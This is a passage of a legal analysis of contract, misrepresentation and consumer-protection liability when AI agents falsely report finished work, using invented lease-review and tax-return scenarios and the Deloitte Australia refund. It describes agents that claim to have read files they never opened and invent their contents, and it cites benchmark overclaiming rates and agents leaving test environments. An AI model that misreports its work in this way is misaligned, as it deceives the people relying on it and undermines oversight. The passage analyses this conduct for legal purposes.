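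The American rules on human agents would also cause trouble if courts applied them directly to software. A principal is normally treated as knowing what its agent knows about the job. The firm in variant C would then "know" that 70 leases were unopened because its agent's log recorded it, and the firm would look like a liar even though it had itself been misled. The firm would rely on the adverse-interest rule, under which an agent's knowledge does not count as the principal's if the agent acts against the principal and intends to serve only its own purposes or someone else's. The usual example is an embezzling bookkeeper, who will not report the theft.

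This rule fits poorly when an agent misleads its own user. The law does not recognise the agent as having purposes of its own. Even if it counted seeking a grader's approval as such a purpose, the agent was still producing a review that earned the firm £40,000. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court confined the rule to agents who have totally abandoned the principal's interests, as in outright theft, and refused to apply it to fraud that benefits the company. The rule also does not apply where imputing the agent's knowledge to the principal is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith, as the lease client did. The rule would be more useful to the firm if it sued the developer and the developer argued that the firm already knew what its agent had recorded.

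The approach in *Armstrong v Strain* is more sensible, because it starts with the beliefs of the people who spoke. In variant C, the partner made the statement and believed the review. Even if a court treated the agent's log as a kind of knowledge, it could not combine that knowledge with the partner's honest statement to find fraud.

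## Contract: promises broken without any intent

A partner who honestly believed the lease review did not commit deceit over the invented terms, even if colleagues knew that 70 files had failed to open. The firm may still have broken its contract. Breach depends on what the firm promised and what it delivered, so the client does not have to prove what anyone knew. The client also does not need a rule that treats the agent's conduct as the firm's, because the firm made the promise itself and remains bound by it even if it hands the work to a subcontractor or a program.

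Mishcon de Reya quotes the UKJT's view that having AI as the subject of a contract "poses no special difficulty". But a client with a weak contract may have little protection. Enyo Law reports that the UKJT thinks a loss generally stays with whoever suffers it if nobody was at fault and nobody gave a warranty.

### Promises of a result and promises of care

A firm that promises a result, such as "we will read all 200 leases", breaks that promise if it doesn't deliver, however hard it tried. If it instead promises to "review the leases with reasonable care", it breaks the promise only if it worked less carefully than a reasonably competent firm would have.

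If a contract doesn't mention care, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a term under English law that a business will carry out a service "with reasonable care and skill". HCR Law's *Spring inspection* (2026) notes that this term applies automatically unless the parties expressly exclude it. The parties can also agree to a stricter promise.

The same contract can contain both kinds of promise. In *Platform Funding v Bank of Scotland* (2008), a lender hired a valuer to inspect and value a particular house, but the borrower tricked the valuer into inspecting a different one. A majority of the Court of Appeal found a breach of contract even though the valuer had not been careless. The valuer's promise to value the right house was unqualified, although the valuation itself required only care.

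The lease client could make a similar argument. Interpreting a break clause calls for care and judgment, but opening the file is part of the job the firm agreed to do. The case also weakens the excuse that the agent misled the firm, since the borrower had misled the valuer. In the firm's favour, courts are reluctant to find that a professional guaranteed an outcome. In *Thake v Maurice* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a surgeon who had described a vasectomy as irreversible had not guaranteed permanent sterility. But a firm can check whether somebody opened a file, so it has more control over that than a surgeon has over how a body heals.

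| Variant | "We will read all 200 leases" | "We will take reasonable care" |
|---|---|---|
| A: partner knew | Broken | Broken |
| B: partner suspected and chose not to look | Broken | Broken |
| C: firm believed the agent and checked nothing | Broken | Almost certainly broken, since even a small check would have exposed the inventions |
| D: firm checked a sample of 20 | Broken, if the agent did not read the five leases it invented terms for | Perhaps not broken, if a competent firm would have stopped at 20 |

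In variant D, the whole case could depend on the wording of the firm's promise. If the firm promised to read every lease, the client only has to show that it missed five. If the firm promised reasonable care, the client has to show that a competent firm would have checked more, which probably requires an expert witness.

Even the stricter wording is open to argument, because "we will read" does not specify whether a person or a program will do the reading, or how much of each lease they must read. OverclaimBench counted a file as read if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it, and no client would accept that standard for a lease.

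### What the client can recover

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the client where it would have been if the firm had kept its promise. With accurate lease terms, the client would have paid £4.6m or walked away, so its claim starts with the £400,000 it overpaid. As in negligence, it would probably not recover the £500,000 it lost when the market fell, even if the firm had broken a strict promise. The cap would reduce the claim to £200,000.

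A refund is simpler to ask for, but a business client has no general right to one. It can reclaim the whole fee if it received nothing of value or if the contract provides for a refund. The firm would point to the 130 genuine summaries and offer £14,000, the share of the fee for the other 70. In variant D, the same calculation gives £1,000. The client could reply, with good reason, that the review is worth very little to it because it cannot tell the genuine summaries from the invented ones without checking all 200. But it can't recover both its full overpayment and the full fee, because it would have had to pay the fee to get a proper review.

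The client could also ask the firm to correct the review. A correction would have helped before the purchase, but afterwards the client could mainly use it to work out how much it overpaid.

Finally, a client can terminate the contract if the breach deprives it of substantially the whole benefit, or if a clause allows termination for a lesser breach. Termination is of little use once a firm has delivered a one-off review. It is more useful against a supplier whose agent produces a report every month, because a client that discovers one fabrication has reason to doubt every later report.

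### The Deloitte Australia refund

The best-known refund of this kind came from the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

On 22 August, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to respond urgently to a journalist's questions about the report's references. According to letters the department released under freedom of information law, the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist, one of them in references on five pages. A journal article attributed to another academic also seemed not to exist. A third academic's article was real, but Deloitte had given it the wrong title and, according to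 the journalist, used it to support a recommendation even though the article argued against a restrictive approach. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media.

The client department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte said it had told its client what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied that Deloitte had never attributed the errors to AI when it apologised to her staff, and asked it to correct the record.

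Rishniw also demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. She said the payment had depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract price of about A$440,000.

Rishniw could make this demand without accusing anyone of fraud or showing that the false citations had cost the department money. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were sound. That could have been a strong defence to a claim for damages, but it was much less relevant to whether Deloitte had earned an instalment tied to the report's quality. A client that ties part of the fee to quality therefore has a useful remedy even when it can't prove a loss.

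Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September. Its covering letter mentioned a new passage about the agreed use of AI on the technical work, but no equivalent passage about the citations. In October, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised in a letter to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which comes close to admitting a lack of reasonable care. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections in February 2026. The parties settled the matter by letter, so no court decided what Deloitte had promised.

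### Later disputes over consulting reports

Two more disputes over Deloitte's work followed. In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers.

In New Zealand, Wellington's council paid NZ$435,000 for a Deloitte report that found it had 330 too many staff. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists the errors that later emerged. Deloitte had counted some current employees again as vacant posts, treated every employee as full-time when adding up salaries, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. The report overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million. According to council papers, a more accurate figure for the surplus was 284, and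 other wrong assumptions might remain.

The mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written large parts of the report but did not say which. Deloitte replied that it uses AI tools "where appropriate", that a human must sign off the analysis, and that it was satisfied with the conclusions. Who is right hardly matters for a contract claim, because double-counting employees is the same error whether a consultant or a model made it. The council can also prove the double-counting more easily than who wrote a paragraph. AI use would matter more if the contract restricted it or if Deloitte had charged for human work that nobody did.

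Such errors may be common. In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, Randall (2026) reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals surveyed believed an AI-generated error had reached client work. The headline goes further than the survey, which measured beliefs rather than counting errors. Still, a firm that signs a contract today would struggle to argue that such errors were unforeseeable.

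### False statements before the contract

A client may also have a claim for misrepresentation over what the firm said to win the work. According to New Law Journal, the false statement must come from the other party to the contract or that party's agent. The lease review itself does not qualify against the firm, because the client had already hired the firm when the review arrived, and it bought the property from somebody else. But a claim in the firm's proposal that "our agent reads every page of every lease" could qualify if it was false and the client hired the firm because of it.

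Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes this claim much easier to bring than deceit. The client must show that the statement was false and that the client suffered loss by entering the contract. The firm is then liable unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so. The belief must last until the parties make the contract. If the partner sends an honest proposal on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the agent skips scanned files, the firm must correct the proposal before the client signs on Thursday.

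The firm's only grounds may be the agent's own report. Suppose the firm tested the agent on 50 leases before making its proposal. The agent opened only 30 but reported that it had read all 50, and the firm repeated that claim to the client.

The firm would argue that businesses reasonably rely on reports from their staff all the time. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), however, the Court of Appeal required more than an honest belief in a usually reliable source. The owners of two barges overstated how much the barges could carry, because their manager remembered a figure that was wrong in Lloyd's Register, the standard reference book. The correct figure was in shipping documents that the manager had seen. A majority held that the owners had not proved that they had reasonable grounds for preferring the register's figure.

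The agent's log is like those shipping documents, because the firm had it and it would have shown that 20 leases were unopened. The agent's report is also a less reliable source than Lloyd's Register. In the OverclaimBench tests, at most about 47% of the agents' claims of a complete review were true. The rate could be much higher for other work, but the firm would have to produce evidence of that.

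An agent's unsupported account of its own work is therefore unlikely to count as reasonable grounds if the firm could have checked the log. A firm that compared the report with the log, or a fair sample of the summaries with the leases, would have a much stronger defence even if it missed something.

The Act can also lead to higher damages than an ordinary claim for carelessness. An annotated copy published by PacLII, a free legal database, cites *Royscott Trust v Rogerson* (1991), in which the Court of Appeal held that damages under section 2(1) follow the rules for fraud. In the lease review, suppose the seller's agent, not the firm's, had invented the lease terms, and the seller had given them to the client before the sale. Because the seller is a party to the purchase contract, it would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the terms. If it could not, the client might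 recover the full £900,000, including the market fall, without proving that anyone lied. *Royscott* is controversial, and in *Smith New Court* Lord Steyn left open whether it was right to treat an honest speaker like a fraudster.

The client could also ask to rescind the contract, which means undoing it and returning both sides to where they started. Under section 2(2), if the misrepresentation was not fraudulent, a court can refuse and award damages instead. It might do so if the error was small and undoing a £5.0m purchase would cause the seller much greater harm.

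### Whether the cap is reasonable

The client could challenge the £200,000 cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a cap in a firm's standard terms, or one that limits liability for carelessness, has effect only if it is reasonable. The firm must prove that the cap was reasonable, given what both sides knew or should have known when they made the contract. The court also considers the firm's resources and how easily it could have bought insurance. The Misrepresentation Act applies the same test to terms that limit liability for false statements made before the contract. Consumer contracts have separate rules.

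*St Albans v International Computers* (1996) also concerned a costly software error. International Computers (ICL) supplied a program that overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, but the courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was much the stronger party and had £50 million of insurance.

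The lease firm is in a better position than ICL. Its cap is five times its fee, and a business spending £5.0m on property can usually shop around or pay more for a higher limit. A court would probably uphold the cap in variants C and D. The client's best arguments would be that the firm had insurance far above the cap, or that every competing firm insisted on a similar limit.

Because the court looks at the time of the contract, the agent's later fabrications cannot make a reasonable cap unreasonable, but what the firm already knew about the agent could. If the firm's own tests had shown that the agent often falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and the firm kept quiet about this while negotiating a low cap, a judge would be less likely to find the cap reasonable.

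New York courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, but in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) the state's highest court refused to let a fire alarm company rely on one if it had been grossly negligent, meaning recklessly indifferent to the rights of others. A client in variant C could argue that checking none of 200 leases was grossly negligent. England has no general rule of this kind, so a cap there can cover even gross negligence.

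### Whether a cap covers invented work

In English law, a party cannot exclude liability for its own fraud, but the position is less clear when its agent commits the fraud. The leading case is *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Limited and others v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), which concerned insurance for loans to film producers. Humphreys explains that the bank knew very little about films and relied on brokers to negotiate the policy. The insurers later refused to pay, alleging that the brokers had hidden facts and made fraudulent or negligent statements. The bank invoked a clause giving it "no liability of any nature" for information from others.

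The House of Lords held that these words did not cover fraud by the brokers. *New HL Case* (Neyers, 2003) reports that Lords Bingham, Hoffmann and Steyn thought a clause might be able to exclude liability for an agent's fraud, but that this one did not. Lord Hobhouse thought no clause could. The question may stay unsettled for a long time, because few businesses would sign a contract that openly asked them to accept fraud by the other side's agents.

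Under this reasoning, a general cap would not protect the lease firm against a dishonest associate. The reasoning does not directly help a client misled only by a program's output, because a program is not a legal agent and cannot commit fraud. That client would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning.

The argument for extending it is that Lord Bingham based his interpretation on businesses' expectation that the people they deal with will be honest. A court therefore needs very clear words before it will find that a business gave up its remedy for dishonesty. A client probably makes a similar assumption about the firm's agent. The client may expect the agent to misread a clause, but not to report on 70 leases it never opened. If the contract limits liability only for "errors in AI output", the client could fairly argue that the words do not cover a false account of the work.

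The argument for applying the cap is stronger if the clause limits liability for "any breach of this agreement". An invented lease summary is plainly a breach. Courts have reason to read such words narrowly when fraud is involved because fraud is serious, but its seriousness depends on a guilty person. It is also increasingly hard for a business client to claim that it never imagined an AI agent would make things up. Under current law, the £200,000 cap would probably hold in variants C and D if the firm drafted it in general terms.

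Clients can solve this problem by negotiating. Many contracts already remove the cap for fraud or deliberate default. A client could ask for a clause that also removes it for invented content and false reports of completed work, whether a person or an AI agent produced them. The firm might refuse, especially if the developer's standard terms would prevent it from passing on the loss.

### Contracts made by software

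An agent can also make the promise that another agent later breaks. Suppose the client's purchasing agent asks the firm's sales agent for a quote. The sales agent offers to "read all 200 leases in full by Friday" for £40,000, and the purchasing agent accepts before anyone at either business has seen the exchange.

In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with this situation. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. An "electronic agent" under the Act is a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Section 14 provides that:

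- two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms;
- an individual can form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free to refuse, if they know or have reason to know that it will complete the transaction;
- ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The firm could therefore be bound by a promise of a result that none of its lawyers would have made. It could not escape just by showing that no human approved the wording. It might escape if the client had known that the offer was a mistake, for example because the sales agent had quoted £4 instead of £40,000. Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo some typing errors if the other side's program gave them no chance to correct the order, but it does not help a business whose own program makes a bad offer.

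England has no equivalent of section 14, but its courts would probably reach a similar result in simple cases. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal readily found a contract between a driver and a car park that had only a ticket machine at its entrance. But a machine that issues the same ticket to every driver is much easier to fit into the law than an agent that writes its own terms.

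### Clauses for agent work

Australia's government has published some of the most detailed contract terms for suppliers that use AI. AGS, the government's legal service, reports that the government published model clauses on 17 March 2025, three months after the employment department hired Deloitte. One clause, which DDG quotes, requires a seller that intends to use AI to "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval". Templates from the Department of Finance let agencies refuse AI use or ask bidders which systems they will use, how and to what extent. If the agency agrees, the supplier may use only the approved systems, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records.

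Approval works best when it covers tasks as well as systems. The employment department had approved AI for analysing code, but Deloitte linked the errors to tools used to summarise a case and format citations. Approval would not have protected the lease client, which may have known that an agent would read the leases.

Other clauses prevent a supplier from using AI as an excuse. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes planned terms that keep consultants fully responsible for their services whether or not they use AI. These terms mostly confirm the ordinary rule. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) goes further by suggesting that deliverables "must be free from material inaccuracies, misleading content, or fabricated sources". Such a clause promises a result, so the client in variant D would have a claim even if the firm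 had taken every reasonable precaution.

A supplier will want to be paid for that risk, so some clients may prefer a promise about checking. A general duty to check quality adds little to reasonable care, and the firm in variant D could say it had met that duty. A useful clause would specify who compares the agent's findings with the originals and how many they check. For the lease review, it might require a qualified lawyer to check 90 randomly chosen leases, which would very probably have exposed the inventions even in variant D. The agent could also attach a page number to every rent and date it reports, to make each comparison much quicker.

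Clients also need the right to inspect the records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, written for agencies that buy AI systems, contains terms on human oversight, logging and a "circuit breaker" for stopping the system, but its clause on auditing the seller's AI records is optional.

The model clauses also have a gap in timing. King & Wood Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that a supplier's duty to hand over records on request lasts only while it is using AI to deliver the service. The lease client might discover the inventions a year after the firm finished its work. English law normally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, so a client should ask the firm to keep the logs at least that long.

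Record-keeping duties can also fall on the wrong party. The law firm JWS (2025) objects that the Australian clauses overlook the buyer's role. If the buyer controls the data and systems the agent uses, the seller may be unable to check the output or keep the required records. A buyer that runs the seller's agent on its own servers should therefore agree to keep the logs.

The software surrounding the agent should produce the logs, whoever keeps them, because it can record each file as the agent opens it. A log that the agent writes or can edit may contain the same false claim that the client is trying to check.

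## Consumer protection: deception judged by its effect

Consumer protection law prohibits statements that are likely to mislead buyers, even if nobody meant to mislead them. This helps people who buy cheap services online, because they could rarely afford to prove what the seller knew. They also usually have to accept the seller's terms, whereas a business client can negotiate over logs and liability caps.

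Intent is usually irrelevant because the main purpose of consumer protection laws against deception is to keep false statements out of the market. A customer loses as much through a seller's honest mistake as through a lie, and a competitor that describes its service accurately loses the sale either way. The seller can also check its own claims far more easily than thousands of customers can. These reasons apply equally when an AI agent makes the statement.

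### A tax check that never happened

This second example is also invented. A tax company advertises that its AI agent "checks every record you upload". A woman with an ordinary salaried job pays £60 in advance and uploads 30 documents. The agent opens none of them, fills in her tax return from answers she typed into a form, and tells her, "I have checked all your records and your return is complete."

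The return she files leaves out some savings interest shown in one of the documents, so she underpays by £300, and the tax authority later charges her a £90 penalty. The company rents the agent from an outside developer. Nobody at either business knew that the agent had skipped her records.

She has lost the £60 fee and the £90 penalty, but not the £300, which she owed anyway. A claim in deceit would almost certainly fail, because everyone at the company believed what it told her.

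### The American test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy statement that still supplies the test for deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
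3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choices about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the statement deceived anyone. In the tax example, both the advertisement and the agent's report are false, and a reasonable customer would believe them. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and checking the records is mainly what the customer paid for. The 1983 statement also lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices.

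Small print saying that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not protect the company. The FTC holds that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and a customer would not learn from a general warning about mistakes that the agent had opened none of the documents. A money-back guarantee is no defence either, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

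The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it, because customers assume the advertiser has one. Section 526 of the Restatement is similar but requires the speaker to know that the basis is missing. If the tax company never tested whether its agent opens uploaded files, its advertisement could be deceptive under the FTC Act even if the agent usually opens them.

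Evidence of intent can still help the FTC. If a company meant its customers to understand a claim in a particular way, the agency presumes that this understanding is reasonable.

### The UK test

The main British statute is the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose rules on unfair trading took effect in April 2025. A commercial practice is unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, and it involves a misleading action, a misleading omission, an aggressive practice or a lack of professional diligence. The Act treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader could foresee that a practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, the test uses an average member of that group.

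Giving false information about a product is a misleading action, whatever the trader believed. The tax company's advertisement easily meets this test, because people are more likely to pay £60 for a service that checks their records than for one that doesn't.

The agent's report is a slightly harder case because the woman had already paid when she read it. But the Act covers conduct both before and after a sale, and a transactional decision includes deciding whether to keep a product or exercise a contractual right. The report probably stopped her from demanding a refund or a proper check. Coverage after the sale matters for agents' work in general, because customers often see a false completion claim only after they have paid.

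The company would probably also have breached the Act if the agent had returned the finished form without mentioning the records. An omission is misleading if it leaves out something the average consumer needs to know to make an informed decision. A customer about to file a return would want to know that nobody had opened the supporting records.

### European and Australian law

The UK rules descend from the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which uses much the same test. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the directive to honest mistakes in two cases that are closely relevant to AI agents.

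In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that it had exclusive use of certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract but broke the agreement. The EU Court of Justice held that a national court did not have to consider whether the agency had been professionally diligent before finding the advertisement misleading. A tax company that repeats its AI agent's false report is in a similar but arguably weaker position, since it can inspect the agent's log.

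In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company told a Hungarian customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and the mistake cost him less than €20. The court held that a single unintentional error affecting one customer could be a misleading practice, even if he could have found the right date himself. The tax company therefore could not defend itself by showing that its agent handled the other 10,000 returns correctly.

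Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is broader. It prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. Despite the statute's name, the victim need not be a consumer. Both the tax company's advertisement and its agent's report would breach section 18.

Australian courts sometimes excuse a business that only passes on someone else's information. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), a small estate agency produced a brochure containing a surveyor's inaccurate plan of a Sydney waterfront property, with a note that the agency could not guarantee the information. The High Court held by a majority that the agency had not misled the buyers, who were well off and had professional advisers. The tax company could hardly use this argument, because the false statement was about its own service.

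| Law | What makes a statement unlawful | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, section 5 | It is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material | Consumers, including small businesses in many cases | The FTC only |
| UK: 2024 Act | It is false or misleading and likely to change the average consumer's decision | Individuals acting mainly outside their business | Public authorities, with some private rights |
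| EU: 2005 directive | Much the same as in the UK | Individuals acting outside their business | Mainly public authorities and, since 2022, consumers seeking redress |
| Australia: section 18 | It misleads or deceives, or is likely to | Anyone, including companies | The regulator and anyone who suffers loss |

### What the UK regulator expects

On 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that deploy agents. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for what an agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if somebody else designed or supplied the agent. The tax company therefore cannot send its customer to the developer.

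The Act prohibits the trader's own misleading practices, so an authority does not first have to find that the agent committed a wrong. This is consistent with the rule that employers are not vicariously liable for software.

The guidance tells businesses to do four things:

- **Disclose.** Tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and do not overstate what the AI does.
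- **Test.** Check before launch that the agent respects customers' rights and does not mislead them, including by what it leaves out.
- **Monitor.** Have a person with suitable experience regularly review the agent's work and any complaints.
- **Correct.** Fix prompts or workflows quickly when something goes wrong, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

In one of the CMA's examples, a business whose agent searches for the cheapest deals should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent has looked at, what data it has searched and any limits on its results. A tax service could follow the same advice by giving each customer a list, taken from the software's log, of the documents its agent opened.

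A business that commits a breach can be fined up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may also have to compensate its customers. A small tax company with a turnover of £1m could therefore, in theory, be fined 30% of its annual sales. The CMA would be unlikely to impose a fine close to that for one unread set of records. A company that ignored months of complaints about the same fault would be at much greater risk of a large fine.

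The guidance does not create a safe harbour. A company can test and monitor its agent carefully and still break the law by telling a customer something false, though its care may reduce the fine or protect it from a criminal conviction.

### Where intent and diligence still matter

A misleading action or omission is also a criminal offence under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent, but a trader has a defence if it proves both that:

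- the offence was due to somebody else's act or information, a mistake or accident, or another cause beyond its control; and
- it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

The tax company could call the false report an accident, but it would have to show that it had been diligent. That would be difficult if it had never compared its agent's reports with the logs. If it wants to blame the developer, it must normally give the prosecutor any identifying information it has about the developer at least seven clear days before the trial.

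The developer could then also be guilty if the offence was due to its act or omission, even if the tax company has a defence. Directors can be guilty if they consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect.

A separate offence applies to traders who fall below the standard of professional diligence. It requires knowledge or recklessness, but the Act defines recklessness much more broadly than *Derry v Peek* does. A trader who never considers whether it is meeting the standard counts as reckless, even if it had no reason to suspect a problem. A tax company that assumed its agent worked could therefore be reckless for the purposes of this offence, though not for deceit.

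Diligence also matters when a British consumer claims damages. The Act's new rights of redress have not taken effect. Until they do, MyLawyer's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains, consumers can use the rights in the 2008 regulations. Under those regulations, the misleading practice must have been a significant factor in the consumer's decision to enter the contract or pay. The woman in the tax example would have to base her claim on the advertisement, because she paid before the agent's report came.

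She could ask for a discount of up to the full £60, depending on how serious the practice was, without showing that anyone was at fault. She could also claim the £90 penalty as damages, but the company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the false claim resulted from an accident or a similar cause.

Contract law gives her an easier way to get both sums. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The contract therefore required the company to check every record, and the company breached it no matter how careful it had been.

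In the United States, the FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without proving intent, but it often has to prove more to obtain money. DLA Piper (2026) describes the usual route, in which the agency wins a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then files a second case in federal court. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show against a tax company that honestly believed its agent.

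A company that breaks an FTC rule faces civil penalties only if it actually knew that the conduct was unlawful, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. But once a company is under an FTC order, each violation of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. A seemingly mild settlement can therefore lead to large penalties for the next falsified report.

### Blaming the agent

Under section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code, in the chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it "is not a defense" to a violation of the state's consumer protection statutes that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". The rule first appeared in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* (2024), and the state amended it in 2026. California's AB 316 similarly restricts the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

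The statute is narrow because it defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, simulates human conversation with a consumer, and produces unscripted outputs with little or no human oversight. The tax agent probably fits, since it reports to the customer in ordinary language, but an agent that compiles documents without talking to the consumer might not.

Removing a defence also does not remove the need to prove every element of the violation. Utah's main consumer sales statute has long included a list of deceptive acts for which the supplier must have acted "knowingly or intentionally". If that requirement applied, the tax company could not blame the agent, but it could still argue that it didn't know the report was false. In criminal law, the Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) also focuses on the person, who can be guilty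 of an offence for committing it with AI's help or for intentionally prompting an AI to commit it.

The FTC has no equivalent statute, but its chair, Andrew Ferguson, reached the same conclusion from existing law at a Reuters event in September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as though they were people and, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, compared an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to do.

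The comparison does not quite fit falsified work, since nobody told the tax agent to skip the records. This does not matter under the FTC's test, which holds the company responsible for a misleading statement to its customer even if it gave the agent no such instruction. The remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may have more practical effect. Zweifel-Keegan expects it to create an unofficial federal standard requiring businesses to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. The FTC has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, but it concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that left their test environments, rather than false reports to customers.

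### How the FTC treats claims about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern claims people made about a product rather than the product's own output. Workado, for example, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it (Federal Register, 2025).

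The FTC says the final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such a product without competent and reliable evidence, which the company must also keep. A tax company following the same rule would have to test how often its agent opens uploaded records before promising that it checks every one.

Another case is closer to a falsified deliverable. The media company CMG and two marketing firms sold an "AI-powered" advertising service called Active Listening, which was said to target people based on conversations picked up by their smart devices. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) recounts the FTC's allegation that the service used no voice data and was just email lists resold at a large markup. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the two firms $25,000 each. The alleged deception, like the tax agent's report, was a false account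 of how the work was done, but here people wrote the false claims into the marketing.

Customers may recover little money even from a large judgment. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses with promises of high earnings, accepted an $18 million judgment in 2026. CFO Dive reports that the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay, and that the operators would pay $50,000.

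On 1 July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI outputs. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order about developers that alter their models' answers to comply with state laws. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal starts from the premise that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best and most reliable answer they can. Secretly steering a model away from a correct answer can therefore deceive users.

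The proposal accepts that AI makes mistakes, and DiResta explains that a wrong output alone does not necessarily breach section 5. A company may still deceive its customers if it misrepresents how often errors occur, or if the errors result from a design decision to pursue goals users would not expect.

The woman in the tax example could point to both possibilities. The company's promise to check "every record" implied an error rate close to zero. Its agent may also have learned in training to seek a grader's approval, which is not what she thought she was paying for. The error-rate argument is much stronger, because the proposal targets deliberate steering, and a training side effect the developer is trying to remove is not obviously a design decision.

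A developer can reduce the risk by disclosing what its system really aims to do. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require the disclosure to make clear that the company is prioritising something other than what consumers asked for or would expect. A figure on overclaiming in a long system card would hardly make that clear to someone paying £60 to a company other than the developer.

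In comments on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI products are not exempt from section 5 and cited Workado as one of the cases that already show this. The consultation closed on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

### Rytr and suppliers of deceptive tools

The FTC can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, but its reversal in the Rytr case shows that it now uses this power cautiously. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had supplied a tool for deceiving consumers, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for writing reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented.

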